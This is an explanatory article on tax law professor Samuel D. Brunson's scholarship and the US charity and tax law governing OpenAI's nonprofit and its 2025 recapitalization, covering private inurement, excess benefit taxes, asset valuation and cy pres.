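# Samuel D. Brunson on OpenAI's nonprofit status and the conversion of charitable assets

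## Who Samuel D. Brunson is and what he has said about OpenAI

Samuel D. Brunson is a professor of tax law at Loyola University Chicago. He writes mostly about tax exemption, which frees charities and churches from federal income tax, and about how American tax law treats religion. He also writes for The Surly Subgroup, a blog run by a group of tax professors.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, falls within a tax scholar's field because it began as a charity. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. US law lets a charity own a business, but it bars the people who run the charity and the investors in the business from taking the charity's assets for themselves. So when OpenAI's leaders set out in 2024 to give investors ordinary shares, they faced questions about what the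 nonprofit owned, what it was worth, and who had to check the price. Charity lawyers already knew these questions from nonprofit hospitals. A New York Times report of 1 December 2026, reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), ranked the nonprofit as the largest charity in the country.

Searches found no blog post, article, interview or press quotation in which Brunson discusses OpenAI, though one may exist, most likely on the blog. He has written a body of work on the law relevant to the case, but the published arguments about OpenAI itself come from other scholars.

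### Career

Brunson earned a degree in English, with a minor in Portuguese, from Brigham Young University in 2000 and intended to become an author. He discovered tax law at Columbia Law School, according to a January 2026 Loyola University Chicago profile, *Samuel D. Brunson*. He graduated from Columbia in 2004 and that October joined the tax department of Willkie Farr & Gallagher, a New York law firm.

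He stayed there until 2009, apart from a year as clerk to Judge George W. Miller of the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the federal government, including tax refund suits. His work at the firm dealt with tax law from the investors' side and had little to do with charities. According to the curriculum vitae on file at Loyola University Chicago, it included drafting tax disclosures for mutual funds and hedge funds, writing tax opinions, preparing requests for rulings from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and researching tax issues in mergers and stock market flotations.

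Loyola hired Brunson as an assistant professor in July 2009 and made him a full professor in 2016. He holds the Georgia Reithal chair and, as of January 2026, was also associate dean for academic affairs. His courses have included federal income tax, corporate and partnership tax, international tax, business organizations and nonprofits. Business organizations and nonprofits are both especially relevant to the OpenAI dispute, which involved a charity sitting above a business with outside investors.

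### Books and articles

Most of Brunson's longer work deals with religion. *God and the IRS* (2018) is about disputes between religious taxpayers and the state, and how far tax law should accommodate religious practice. *Between the Temple and the Tax Collector* covers the tax history of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The University of Illinois Press published it in 2025, according to his faculty page at Loyola University Chicago. In general, Brunson thinks the wall between church and state is porous and that each influences the other. He is working on another book, about tariffs and religion.

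His articles are closer to the law that governs OpenAI's nonprofit, and several deal with what an organisation must do, or avoid doing, to keep its tax exemption. Charities may not take part in election campaigns, for instance, but the IRS has seldom punished those that do. In 2011 Brunson wrote about enforcing that ban with an intermediate penalty, less severe than revoking the exemption, and in 2016 he called on the IRS, in the title of an article, to enforce the ban "Even Against Churches". He and David Herzig, another tax professor, wrote about tax exemption and discriminatory fraternities (2015) and about religious exemptions after the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision (2017). A 2020 article covered donor-advised funds, which let donors claim the tax deduction now, though the money may not reach a working charity until years later.

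In 2023 the *Georgia Law Review* published Brunson's article on the tax status of decentralized autonomous organizations, ventures whose members run them through software on a blockchain. Of his listed publications, it comes closest to the subject of a technology venture with an unusual legal form, but it is about how tax law classifies a business and has little to do with charity.

Brunson told the Loyola profile that he wants students to learn from his classes that tax policy "in many ways reflects our values as a society". He said tax rules show what a community has chosen to fund or subsidize and what it wants to be rid of. Tax exemption is a clear example, since Congress gives up revenue so that certain kinds of organisation have more money.

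### The Surly Subgroup

The blog grew out of a conversation among tax professors at the Critical Tax Conference at Tulane Law School in 2016. In its first year it published 206 posts and had readers in 140 countries, according to *The Surly Subgroup Turns One!* (2017). The posts covered subjects such as presidential tax returns, the IRS's treatment of nonprofits and the taxation of Pokémon Go. Several specialists in exempt organisations have written for the blog, including Philip Hackney and Benjamin Leff.

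Brunson's own posts are short, conversational and heavy on footnotes. Many follow a single case over months. The longest-running of these cases concerns the parsonage allowance, which lets "ministers of the gospel" exclude a housing stipend from their taxable income. The Freedom From Religion Foundation, which campaigns for the separation of church and state, sued to strike it down and won in the trial court. An appeals court threw the case out because the plaintiffs had never tried to claim the allowance themselves and so lacked standing, the right to bring the suit. Two of the group's executives then claimed a refund, were refused, sued again and won. Brunson called this second trial court ruling "extremely persuasive", and later worked through the government's appeal briefs in *The Parsonage Allowance in Brief(s)* (2018). The appeals court reversed the ruling in 2019.

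Brunson touched on how the IRS polices tax exemption in two posts from 2017. In *Satan, Tea Parties, and the IRS*, he addressed a complaint that the agency had approved a Satanic group's application in ten days while conservative groups waited months or years. He granted that the story was true, "at least, kind of", but argued that the two sets of applications were not comparable. In the other post, about a threatened lawsuit against an executive order on churches and politics, he warned that any challenger would have to overcome both standing and an agency's freedom to decide when to enforce its own rules. Although Brunson was not writing about OpenAI, these two obstacles help explain why so much of the dispute over the company ended up with state attorneys general.

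### Who did speak about OpenAI

When OpenAI's plans became public in the autumn of 2024, the press quoted other academics. On 12 October, Fortune (2024) quoted Jill Horwitz, a professor of law and medicine at UCLA who has studied OpenAI, on joint ventures between charities and investors. A day later, Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s chances against OpenAI look grim*, quoted Brian Quinn of Boston College and Luís Calderón Gómez of Cardozo Law School on whether a donor can sue a charity that changes course.

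Darryll K. Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University who co-edits a blog for teachers of nonprofit law, says the most about the mechanics. He explained how a charity may sell its business in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024). He and Calderón Gómez both appeared again two weeks later in Hetzner's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI’s problems* (2024). Jones thought a careful sale would likely survive review, while Calderón Gómez said he would probably sue if he were the California attorney general.

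### Nonprofit, tax exemption and public benefit corporation

OpenAI has two nonprofit statuses, granted by different governments, but the headline on Hetzner's November 2024 article for Fortune describes OpenAI as "shedding its nonprofit status", as if there were only one.

When the founders of a nonprofit corporation file a certificate of incorporation with a state, that state's law determines what duties the directors owe and to whom. OpenAI's founders filed theirs in Delaware. As the hosts of Chicago Booth's economics podcast *Capitalisn't* explain, the founders chose a non-stock corporation, which issues no shares, has no owners, and is governed by a board.

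A nonprofit has no owners, but it can make a profit. It may take in more than it spends, own profitable companies and borrow money, as long as it doesn't pay the surplus out to the people who control it. Lawyers call this rule the nondistribution constraint, and it is what separates a nonprofit from a business. Jones explains the same idea in terms of trusts. The directors hold legal power over the assets and have duties toward them, but no right to benefit from them personally. In his account, the true owners are the taxpayers, who helped pay for the assets. This is a tax lawyer's view; a state attorney general would more likely speak of the public, or of the purpose written into the charity's certificate.

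A nonprofit corporation that wants federal tax exemption applies to the IRS, usually under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers organisations with charitable, scientific, religious, educational and similar purposes. OpenAI, Inc. qualified by pledging to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A 501(c)(3) organisation pays no federal income tax on money it earns from its charitable work, and donors may deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

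Leff calculated the value of the second advantage in *What Would Happen if the Johnson Amendment Were Repealed?*, a 2017 post on the Surly blog about political donations. The top tax rate was then 39.6 percent, so a donor at that rate who gave $100 to a charity saved $39.60 in tax. The gift cost the donor about $60, and the Treasury in effect bore the rest. Jones is referring to this subsidy when he calls taxpayers the owners.

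The two statuses do not always go together. Many nonprofits, such as trade associations and social clubs, are not charities and cannot offer donors a deduction. If the IRS revokes a charity's exemption, the corporation starts to owe tax but remains a nonprofit under state law, and its directors must still use its property for the stated purpose.

OpenAI's original nonprofit kept both statuses throughout 2024 and 2025. Its 2024 Form 990, the public return that exempt organisations file each year, names it as OpenAI Foundation, "fka OpenAI Inc", and still lists it as a 501(c)(3). The form reports gross receipts of $691,271 for the year. That autumn, investors had valued the operating company, which the nonprofit controlled, at $157 billion. Nearly all the money was moving through the operating company, so the charity's own revenue was what one might expect of a small local organisation.

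Despite its name, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. It has shareholders, may pay them dividends and owes income tax like any other corporation. Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, its directors must weigh the shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in the company's charter. OpenAI describes the form as one that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission". That duty is weaker than the one a charity's directors owe, which is to put the charity's purpose above all other interests. OpenAI's PBC is different from a California "nonprofit public benefit corporation", which is an ordinary charity.

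### OpenAI in five dates

- **December 2015.** OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware as a nonprofit with the mission of developing artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, for the benefit of humanity.
- **March 2019.** The nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary under its own control, in which Microsoft first invested $1 billion for a share of future profits capped, according to Claims Journal (2026), at 100 times that sum.
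- **December 2024.** OpenAI's board announced the plan that Hays (2024), in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, reported for Fortune, under which a PBC would run the business and, in the passage that the campaign group Not For Private Gain quotes, the nonprofit would pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.
- **May 2025.** The board changed course and said that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, which would still become a PBC, and would also hold a large block of its shares.
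- **October 2025.** OpenAI exchanged the old capped interests for ordinary shares in the PBC and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation, after agreeing to concessions that the California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), announced on the 28th.

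## How a tax-exempt charity could control a capped-profit company

By 2018 OpenAI's board had concluded that donations would never cover the computing power its research needed. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, a letter its lawyers sent to California's attorney general on 15 May 2025. A charity has no shares to sell, so the board set up a company under the charity and sold investors an interest in the company.

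### The chain of ownership

The company began in 2019 as a limited partnership called OpenAI, L.P. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while the limited partners put in money, share the profit and have little control. OpenAI later added more layers. Jones reproduces OpenAI's chart of the structure as of October 2024 in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*.

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., and its board were at the top. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which existed to control the entities below it. The next entity was a holding company that the nonprofit, employees and investors owned jointly. The holding company owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company that ran the business. Microsoft held a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global. Instead of ordinary stock, employees received "profit participation units", which entitled them to a share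 of future profits.

The nonprofit shared the company's profits with many others but kept sole control, because it wholly owned the general partner, which held every decision-making right.

### The profit cap

Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in. Intelligize's *5 Questions Raised by OpenAI’s For-Profit Shift* describes a cap of 100 times the investment, the multiple most often cited, with everything above it going to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million. If that investor's share of the profits came to $150 million, the nonprofit would get the remaining $50 million, but if it came to $80 million, the investor would keep all of it.

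In 2019 the nonprofit transferred assets to the new company. According to OpenAI, it received in exchange a capped interest equal to the assets' fair market value, which an independent valuer had assessed. This interest was in addition to the nonprofit's right to whatever was left once everyone had reached their caps.

Jones doubts that the cap limited anybody. He applies the 100-fold multiple to all $13 billion that Microsoft invested and arrives at a ceiling of $1.3 trillion, which he calls "theoretical, at best". That figure is probably too high, since the 100-fold cap is reported for Microsoft's first $1 billion and may not have covered the later money. But his point holds at much lower multiples. Few start-up investors make even 20 times their money, so a cap at that level would seldom reduce their returns. Jones finds it most telling that investors still wanted the cap removed, even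 though they might never have reached it.

The investors had also accepted terms that an ordinary company would struggle to get. OpenAI warned them that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, that it might never make a profit, and that it could reinvest all its cash in research without owing them anything.

### Why tax law allows it

A charity must operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes, but in practice this means primarily, and courts tolerate other activity if it is insubstantial. Nardini explains in an article for the law firm Akin Gump that a nonprofit would lose its exemption if it mainly ran a for-profit business. Even a charity that keeps its exemption must pay tax on income from a business unrelated to its purpose. Both rules give charities a reason to put a large business in a separate company. Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities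 with For-Profit LLCs* gives the example of the Nature Conservancy, one of the largest American charities, which controls an investment unit called NatureVest.

If the separate company is a corporation, it pays corporate income tax like any competitor, and the charity generally owes no tax on the dividends it receives. The IRS doesn't normally treat the company's business as the charity's own, provided the company is genuinely separate.

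A partnership is a harder case for a charity. It pays no income tax itself. Instead, the partners owe tax on their shares of its income, and the IRS treats its activities as if each partner carried them on directly. A charity in partnership with investors is therefore partly engaged, for tax purposes, in making money for them. The IRS once held that this alone was incompatible with exemption. The Tax Court ruled against it in 1980 in a case about the Plumstead Theatre Society, a charity that had sold limited partnership interests in a play to raise money for the production. The court found nothing disqualifying in the deal, and an appeals court agreed in 1982.

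Nonprofit hospitals that needed private capital then pressed for clearer rules, and the IRS responded with Revenue Ruling 98-15 in 1998. The ruling compares two hypothetical charities, each of which has put its hospital into a joint venture with a for-profit company. The first charity keeps its exemption because it appoints three of the venture's five board members, the governing documents put the health of the community ahead of the owners' profits, and each side's returns are proportional to its contribution. The second charity loses its exemption because it can no longer make the hospital serve its charitable purpose. The two sides appoint equal numbers of directors, a subsidiary of the for-profit partner manages the hospital, and nothing obliges the venture to put charitable purposes first.

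OpenAI's structure resembled the first hospital's but gave the charity more control in one respect, since investors appointed no directors. The ruling doesn't require proof that private money is indispensable. Jones reads it as requiring only that the venture "better serve" the charitable purpose, which a laboratory that has run out of donors can show fairly easily.

OpenAI also benefited from being a public charity rather than a private foundation. A private foundation, typically funded by one family or company, can in most cases own no more than 20 percent of a business, counting its insiders' holdings. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2025) criticises US law for restricting foundations tightly while letting other nonprofits control businesses "with few safeguards against outside investor influence". It proposes requiring more independence from people with a financial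 stake in the subsidiary.

### Private inurement and private benefit

Even if a charity controls the company, section 501(c)(3) bars any part of the charity's net earnings from going to a "private shareholder or individual". Pipkin (2025), in *Nonprofits Use of For Profits*, gives the regulatory definition of that phrase, which is someone with a personal and private interest in the organisation's activities. This usually means founders, directors, senior managers and their families. The ban on private inurement has no minimum amount, so a charity can in principle lose its exemption over a small sum.

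The ban on private inurement doesn't stop a charity from paying insiders. When a charity pays an engineer a market salary, it gets work of equal value in return. Inurement occurs when the charity gives an insider more than it gets back, or when its earnings simply go to the person in charge.

The private benefit test covers everyone, including investors with no role in running the charity, but it is less strict because it allows incidental benefit. The IRS asks whether the private gain is a necessary by-product of the charitable work, and whether it is small compared with the public benefit. The first condition favours OpenAI, which needed capital and had to offer a return to get it. The second is much harder to meet when investors could receive up to 100 times their investment.

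Three IRS letters, which bind only the organisations that received them, show how the agency applies these tests to founders with companies of their own:

- The IRS refused exemption to a mentoring group that described itself as the "nonprofit arm" of a business its founder ran, a case covered in *Private Benefit Doctrine Precludes Exemption*.
- It revoked the exemption of a foster care charity because earnings had gone to the founder and his wife. McDermott Will & Emery's *Caution for Nonprofits Doing Business with Insiders* notes that the agency never alleged excessive pay.
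- In the IRS's *Determination Letter 202547023* (2025), a charity had given its main operation to its founders' company for nothing and sent the company contributions and tax refunds as well. It also lost its exemption.

The third case is the closest to what OpenAI's critics feared. It differs from OpenAI's account of 2019 in that it involves no payment. If the independent valuation was sound, the nonprofit exchanged its assets for an interest of equal worth. If the valuer set the price too low, the other owners gained the difference.

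### What passed through the nonprofit itself

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 and OpenAI's return for 2024 give these figures for the nonprofit alone:

| Year | Revenue | Grants paid | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $44,485 | $363,333 | $18,795,584 |
| 2023 | $5,363,248 | $2,641,712 | $22,678,253 |
| 2024 | $691,271 | $7,610,333 | $14,665,036 |

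Contributions of about $5 million made up almost all of the nonprofit's 2023 revenue. In 2024 contributions fell to $4,433, and the rest of its revenue was investment income. The nonprofit had two employees in 2023 and one in 2024.

The total assets of $14.7 million on the 2024 return can't include the stake in the capped-profit company at anything near its market value. In January 2026, after the restructuring had turned that stake into shares, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) put the charity's assets at roughly $130 billion, nearly 9,000 times as much. Both returns disclosed that the nonprofit controlled the operating companies and held an interest in them, but a reader could not have worked out the value of that interest from the asset total.

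The filings also show how OpenAI justified the exemption. In the 2023 return, OpenAI called the nonprofit "the governing body for all of OpenAI" and listed the release of GPT-4 and the free version of ChatGPT among the milestones reached through the nonprofit's control of the company. On that view, the charity's main work was directing the business and its grants were secondary, so the exemption depended heavily on whether the charity actually directed the business.

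### The charge and OpenAI's reply

On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to intervene. Most of the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* concerns the duty under state law to keep charitable assets in charitable use. But the petitioners also argued that OpenAI's nonprofit was violating its federal tax exemption, because its assets were serving the private interests of employees and investors.

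OpenAI's lawyers replied in the letter of 15 May, which became public when the newsletter Obsolete obtained it (*What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*). They wrote that the nonprofit had always operated exclusively for its charitable purpose. They conceded that employees and investors gained from the business, but argued that such private gain is not in itself inurement. Employees needed a share in the company's success, they said, because rivals would otherwise hire them away. They also saw "nothing unusual or improper" about a charity working through a for-profit company it controls, and gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser and has struck deals with Google and Yahoo.

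The reply is right that, legally, private gain alone proves nothing. Its comparison to Mozilla is weaker, because Mozilla's foundation owns all of its subsidiary and Google is a customer with no claim on the profits, whereas OpenAI had outside investors with such a claim. Revenue Ruling 98-15 would have been a better authority for OpenAI's lawyers to cite.

The nonprofit's control may have been only formal. In November 2023 its board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within days. Jones says Microsoft engineered the return, and he concludes that the charity had legal control while Microsoft had "more potent economic control". Staff with a financial interest in the company threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and the directors had no realistic alternative. OpenAI's lawyers attributed the reversal to support from virtually all employees and called the idea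 that staff acted for money an "outrageous claim". They added that Microsoft had never held a board seat, only a non-voting observer's place for less than a year.

Both accounts can be true. Microsoft didn't need a vote if the people the laboratory depended on were ready to quit. But the test in the 1998 ruling is who appoints the board and what the governing documents require, and OpenAI met it on both counts. Jones himself accepts that the venture met the legal requirement. He had said in Fortune that a clash between profit and mission isn't necessarily a problem as long as the mission takes precedence, and he thought this was probably one reason no regulator was known to have challenged OpenAI.

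### Revocation and the excess benefit taxes

If the IRS found a violation, its oldest sanction would be to revoke the exemption. At the 21 percent corporate rate, tax on all of the OpenAI nonprofit's 2024 revenue would have come to about $145,000. The charity would have paid it, and anyone who had profited improperly would have kept the gain.

In 1996, Congress added a more precise tool, section 4958 of the tax code, which taxes insiders who receive an "excess benefit" from a charity. The excess benefit is the value of what the charity gives the insider minus the value of what it gets in return. The tax applies to anyone who was in a position to substantially influence the charity during the previous five years.

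Suppose an insider pays a charity $60 million for an asset worth $100 million. The insider owes a tax of 25 percent of the $40 million excess benefit, or $10 million, and must also correct the deal, essentially by returning the $40 million with interest. If the insider doesn't do so in time, a second tax of 200 percent adds $80 million, for a total tax of $90 million. Managers who knowingly approved the deal owe a smaller tax. The IRS can impose these taxes whether or not it revokes the charity's exemption.

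This calculation depends on valuing the asset at $100 million. If a defensible valuation puts it at $60 million, there is no excess and no tax. OpenAI answered "No" to the question on its 2023 and 2024 returns about whether it had engaged in an excess benefit transaction, but those answers are self-reported.

Brunson's 2011 article "Reigning in Charities" considered the same problem of penalties under the campaigning ban. The argument for a penalty short of revocation is that regulators hesitate to use a sanction that may destroy the organisation. In *A New Johnson Amendment*, Brunson calls the campaigning penalty "draconian" and says this is partly why the IRS rarely enforces the ban. The existing excise tax on campaign spending applies in addition to revocation, not instead of it. Brunson is not commenting on OpenAI here, and section 4958 already provides a penalty short of revocation for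 insider deals.

The IRS would still have to be willing to impose a milder penalty. Brunson's *Dear IRS, It Is Time to Enforce the Campaigning Prohibition* (2016) argued that the agency's inaction harmed the rule of law, taxpayers and churches, but accepted that taxpayers could not challenge it in court. Critics of OpenAI's exemption are in much the same position. When California's justice department turned down Elon Musk's request to sue in the state's name, it said that compliance with the federal exemption was for the IRS to determine. Members of the public can send the IRS complaints, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, did so in July 2025, according to AI CERTs. Taxpayer confidentiality rules generally prevent the agency from saying whether it has opened an examination.

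## Legal limits on moving a charity's assets into a for-profit company

A charity can't become a business by changing its legal form, as a partnership might become a corporation. It must stay a charity or cease to exist, as Jones explained in his Bloomberg Law article. In what people loosely call a conversion, the charity sells some or all of its assets to a for-profit company and holds money or shares in their place.

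The money or shares then carry the same restriction as the assets they replaced. If a charity sells its only building for $10 million, it must spend the $10 million on its purpose, and the directors can't divide the money among themselves. Jones calls this "charitable immortality".

Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of a nonprofit AI laboratory, asked in GeekWire's *Don't let the OpenAI soap opera hide the precedent* whether a charity funded by tax-deductible gifts can turn into a corporation. According to Jones, it can't. But a sale can still transfer the same business to private owners, so the public's protection depends on the conditions the law attaches to the sale.

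Searches found no account by Brunson of these conditions. Hwang and Lund (2025) thank him for comments on their *Columbia Law Review* article about nonprofits that run businesses, but the acknowledgment doesn't include his views.

### Identifying the assets

A charity has to work out what it owns before anyone can price its assets, and this is harder for a laboratory than for a charity whose main asset is a building. Beaty (2024), in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*, reported that experts had asked whether the nonprofit's assets included patents, products and licences, and what its control over the subsidiaries was worth.

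Health insurers' conversions had already shown that a list of assets can easily be incomplete. When Premera Blue Cross, an insurer in Washington and Alaska, announced its conversion in 2002, it offered to put stock into a nonprofit. According to Consumer Reports' *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), Premera didn't explain whether the stock's value would reflect the Blue Cross trademark, its goodwill, its contracts with doctors and hospitals, or its subscriber lists.

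OpenAI's lawyers described the nonprofit's charitable assets as "principally" its capped and residual interests in the capped-profit company. That description omits the nonprofit's right to run the company and covers only its right to receive money. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA, and her colleague Jill Horwitz considered control a charitable asset too. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), they argued that a nonprofit giving up control must receive compensation for it, as well as a share in the enormous value OpenAI expected to create.

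### Setting the price

The buyer must pay at least fair market value at the time of the sale, which is the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if both were informed and neither was under pressure. OpenAI's nonprofit had raised about $130 million in contributions, according to ProMarket, but that amount is a poor guide to what its assets would later sell for.

One way to price a charity's assets is to invite bids, but the terms of a deal can discourage bidders. In 1999 the insurer Anthem offered $155 million for Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado. A rival, WellPoint, had offered $266 million, although it promised the new charitable foundation only $10 million more than Anthem did. Under an earlier agreement, if the Colorado plan chose another buyer, it would owe Anthem $6 million plus half the difference between the two bids, which was about $55 million. WellPoint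 withdrew when the plan wouldn't say whether those terms applied. According to Consumer Reports, Anthem had been willing to pay $160 million if the plan stopped considering other offers. Consumer groups argued unsuccessfully in court that this was the true market value.

OpenAI had no share price in 2025. The only public bid was Elon Musk's hostile offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that February, which OpenAI's lawyers dismissed as a sham. Law professor Anat Alon-Beck, quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck discusses OpenAI and transparency*, recommended treating any valuation of the company as a range. Traditional methods are less reliable for a business with such unusual assets, and OpenAI disclosed little.

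An example shows how wide the range can be. Suppose, for illustration, that the capped claims on the company total $1 trillion and the nonprofit receives everything above that. The alternative is a 26 percent share of the whole, roughly what the nonprofit held after October 2025.

| Total the company yields | Old residual | 26 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | about $350 billion | about $350 billion |
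| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

The nonprofit's shares and its old residual are worth the same when the total *T*, in trillions of dollars, satisfies *T* − 1 = 0.26*T*, so *T* = 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The nonprofit does better with shares if the total is lower, and with the old residual if it is higher.

Nobody knows which row's outcome will occur, so a valuer has to assign a probability to each. If the only possible outcomes were $500 billion and $3 trillion, the old residual would be worth more on average once the chance of the larger outcome exceeded about 10 percent. Two honest valuers could easily put that chance at 5 percent and 20 percent, and they would then disagree about whether the exchange was fair.

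The Midas Project's objection to the final deal depends on the bottom row. The group argued that the nonprofit was already entitled to the vast majority of the company's cash flows, and that cutting that to 26 percent gave up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The group cited OpenAI's earlier statement that success would bring the nonprofit "orders of magnitude" more than investors would get. The objection is strong if OpenAI succeeds on the scale it has predicted, but fails if the company becomes very large without reaching that scale.

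The example leaves out several things that a real valuation would include:

- **Control.** Neither column puts a price on the right to choose the company's directors.
- **Timing.** The residual pays nothing until the company has paid the capped claims in full, perhaps decades later, while the nonprofit could sell shares much sooner.
- **Risk.** A charity may reasonably prefer a likely $130 billion to a small chance of $2 trillion.
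- **Other interests.** The nonprofit also held a capped interest of its own from 2019, which could have paid out even in the top row. In the 2025 deal it received a warrant, a right to further shares, which by the Midas Project's account takes effect only if the company's value rises tenfold over 15 years.

### Conflicts of interest and approval

The people selling a charity's assets may have a stake in the buyer, such as a director who will own shares in it and so benefits from a low price. Jones writes that the law allows such sales but requires a fair price and a fair process. Directors with a stake must let substitutes who have none negotiate. Under a Treasury regulation, the IRS presumes that the price was fair, unless it can show otherwise, if people without a conflict approve the deal in advance, rely on data about comparable deals and record their reasons.

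Directors who sell a company's assets can breach their duties by following a poor process, even if they get a good price. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors of a for-profit company had done so, although the shareholders received a premium for their stock.

Jones thought OpenAI could meet these requirements. Most of its directors were outsiders with no financial interest in the buyer, so the board wouldn't strictly need substitutes, although he thought they might be a good idea. Altman, who was reportedly going to receive shares, would have to avoid acting for the seller. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer at Venable, told Beaty that regulators often defer to a board's judgment if none of its members stands to gain.

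Outside directors can still be under pressure. OpenAI's April 2025 funding round brought in $40 billion, but the company could have to return $20 billion of it if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of the year, according to Chan Loui in ProMarket. The definition of fair market value assumes a seller who can refuse the deal. OpenAI's directors could refuse only by risking half of that funding for the business they were meant to oversee.

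The state attorney general can object to a sale on the public's behalf after the directors have approved it. A change of purpose typically also needs approval from a court, in a case in which the attorney general takes part. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had authority over OpenAI because the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and works and holds assets in California. The charity must also report the sale to the IRS and disclose how it determined the price and whether its insiders have an interest in the buyer.

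### Control, purpose and cy pres

Even if a charity receives a fair price for an asset, it may not have been free to sell it. Suppose a charity exists to protect a particular forest. If it sells the forest to a timber company at full market price and spends the money on schools, it has abandoned its purpose even though it has lost no money.

Control is also separate from financial stake in OpenAI's present structure. A special "Class N" share lets the OpenAI Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its entire 26 percent stake, according to Bracy (2026) in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. The December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with a large stake but no control.

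Chan Loui and Horwitz argued that the December plan changed the nonprofit's purpose, and that the law allows this only in extraordinary circumstances. They relied on the doctrine of cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". A court first asks whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the charity may adopt only a new purpose close to the old one.

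OpenAI's certificate of incorporation gives its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. Chan Loui and Horwitz tested this purpose against the four grounds. It is plainly lawful, and OpenAI thought it possible. A purpose is wasteful when a charity has more money than it can use, but OpenAI said it had too little. The remaining ground is impracticability, which courts rarely apply and have not defined well. OpenAI could argue that investors would no longer fund its research while a nonprofit was in control.

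They doubted that a court would accept this, because OpenAI could still serve its purpose of protecting humanity without being the first to reach artificial general intelligence. Chan Loui pointed out that OpenAI had promised to support another developer if that developer was doing the job better.

They also thought the proposed new purpose was too far from the old one. Grants for health care, education and science can do a lot of good, but most have little to do with how a company develops powerful AI. They set three conditions in case the nonprofit did have to give up control. It should receive fair market value, with enough cash to operate. More than half its board should have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. Its new work should include monitoring AI companies, including OpenAI, and reporting on what they do.

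According to Chan Loui, OpenAI maintained that only the nonprofit's activities would change, and that it would still benefit humanity by using its share of the profits. She considers this plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main activity is overseeing a particular company.

The certificate's wording supports OpenAI more than she allows. The passages she quotes list funding research as one way to serve the purpose and don't mention control of a company. Beaty reports that OpenAI described its purpose as providing funding for AI research, development and distribution when it incorporated. Her case is stronger on what OpenAI did afterwards, because from 2019 it presented the nonprofit's control as the safeguard that made outside investment acceptable. But grants to schools and hospitals would have been hard to defend even on OpenAI's reading, unless they had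 some connection to AI.

*An Open Letter*, from the campaign Not For Private Gain, urged the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control, so a higher price would not have satisfied its signatories. They cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision under which the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty" to advance that purpose and protect its assets.

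### OpenAI's reply on charitable trust

By the time OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition in May 2025, the board had dropped the plan to give up control, so the lawyers could deny that there was any conversion to review. They wrote that the nonprofit would keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and that the company could not be sold or change its mission without the nonprofit's consent.

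The April petition had accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, meaning that it had failed to keep charitable assets in charitable use. The lawyers assumed, for the sake of argument, that all the nonprofit's assets were subject to such a trust. But they argued that the nonprofit still had its interests in the capped-profit company and had received them in a fair exchange. On this view, the nonprofit had swapped one charitable asset for another of equal value, which the law permits.

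The lawyers also distinguished the California cases that the petitioners cited. In *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), a nonprofit had allegedly given charitable assets to its members for nothing. A 1953 case involved a similar transfer to members when a society dissolved, and a 1999 case involved telemarketers who raised money under false pretences. None of these resembles a sale at an independently assessed price, so the lawyers were right that the cases don't decide the matter. The cases do support the general rule that charitable assets must stay charitable, which OpenAI claimed to have followed.

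The reply deals with payment better than with purpose. Its argument about purpose relies on the nonprofit remaining in control. The board had announced that decision only ten days before the letter, after talks with both attorneys general. The reply does not show that the December plan would have been lawful.

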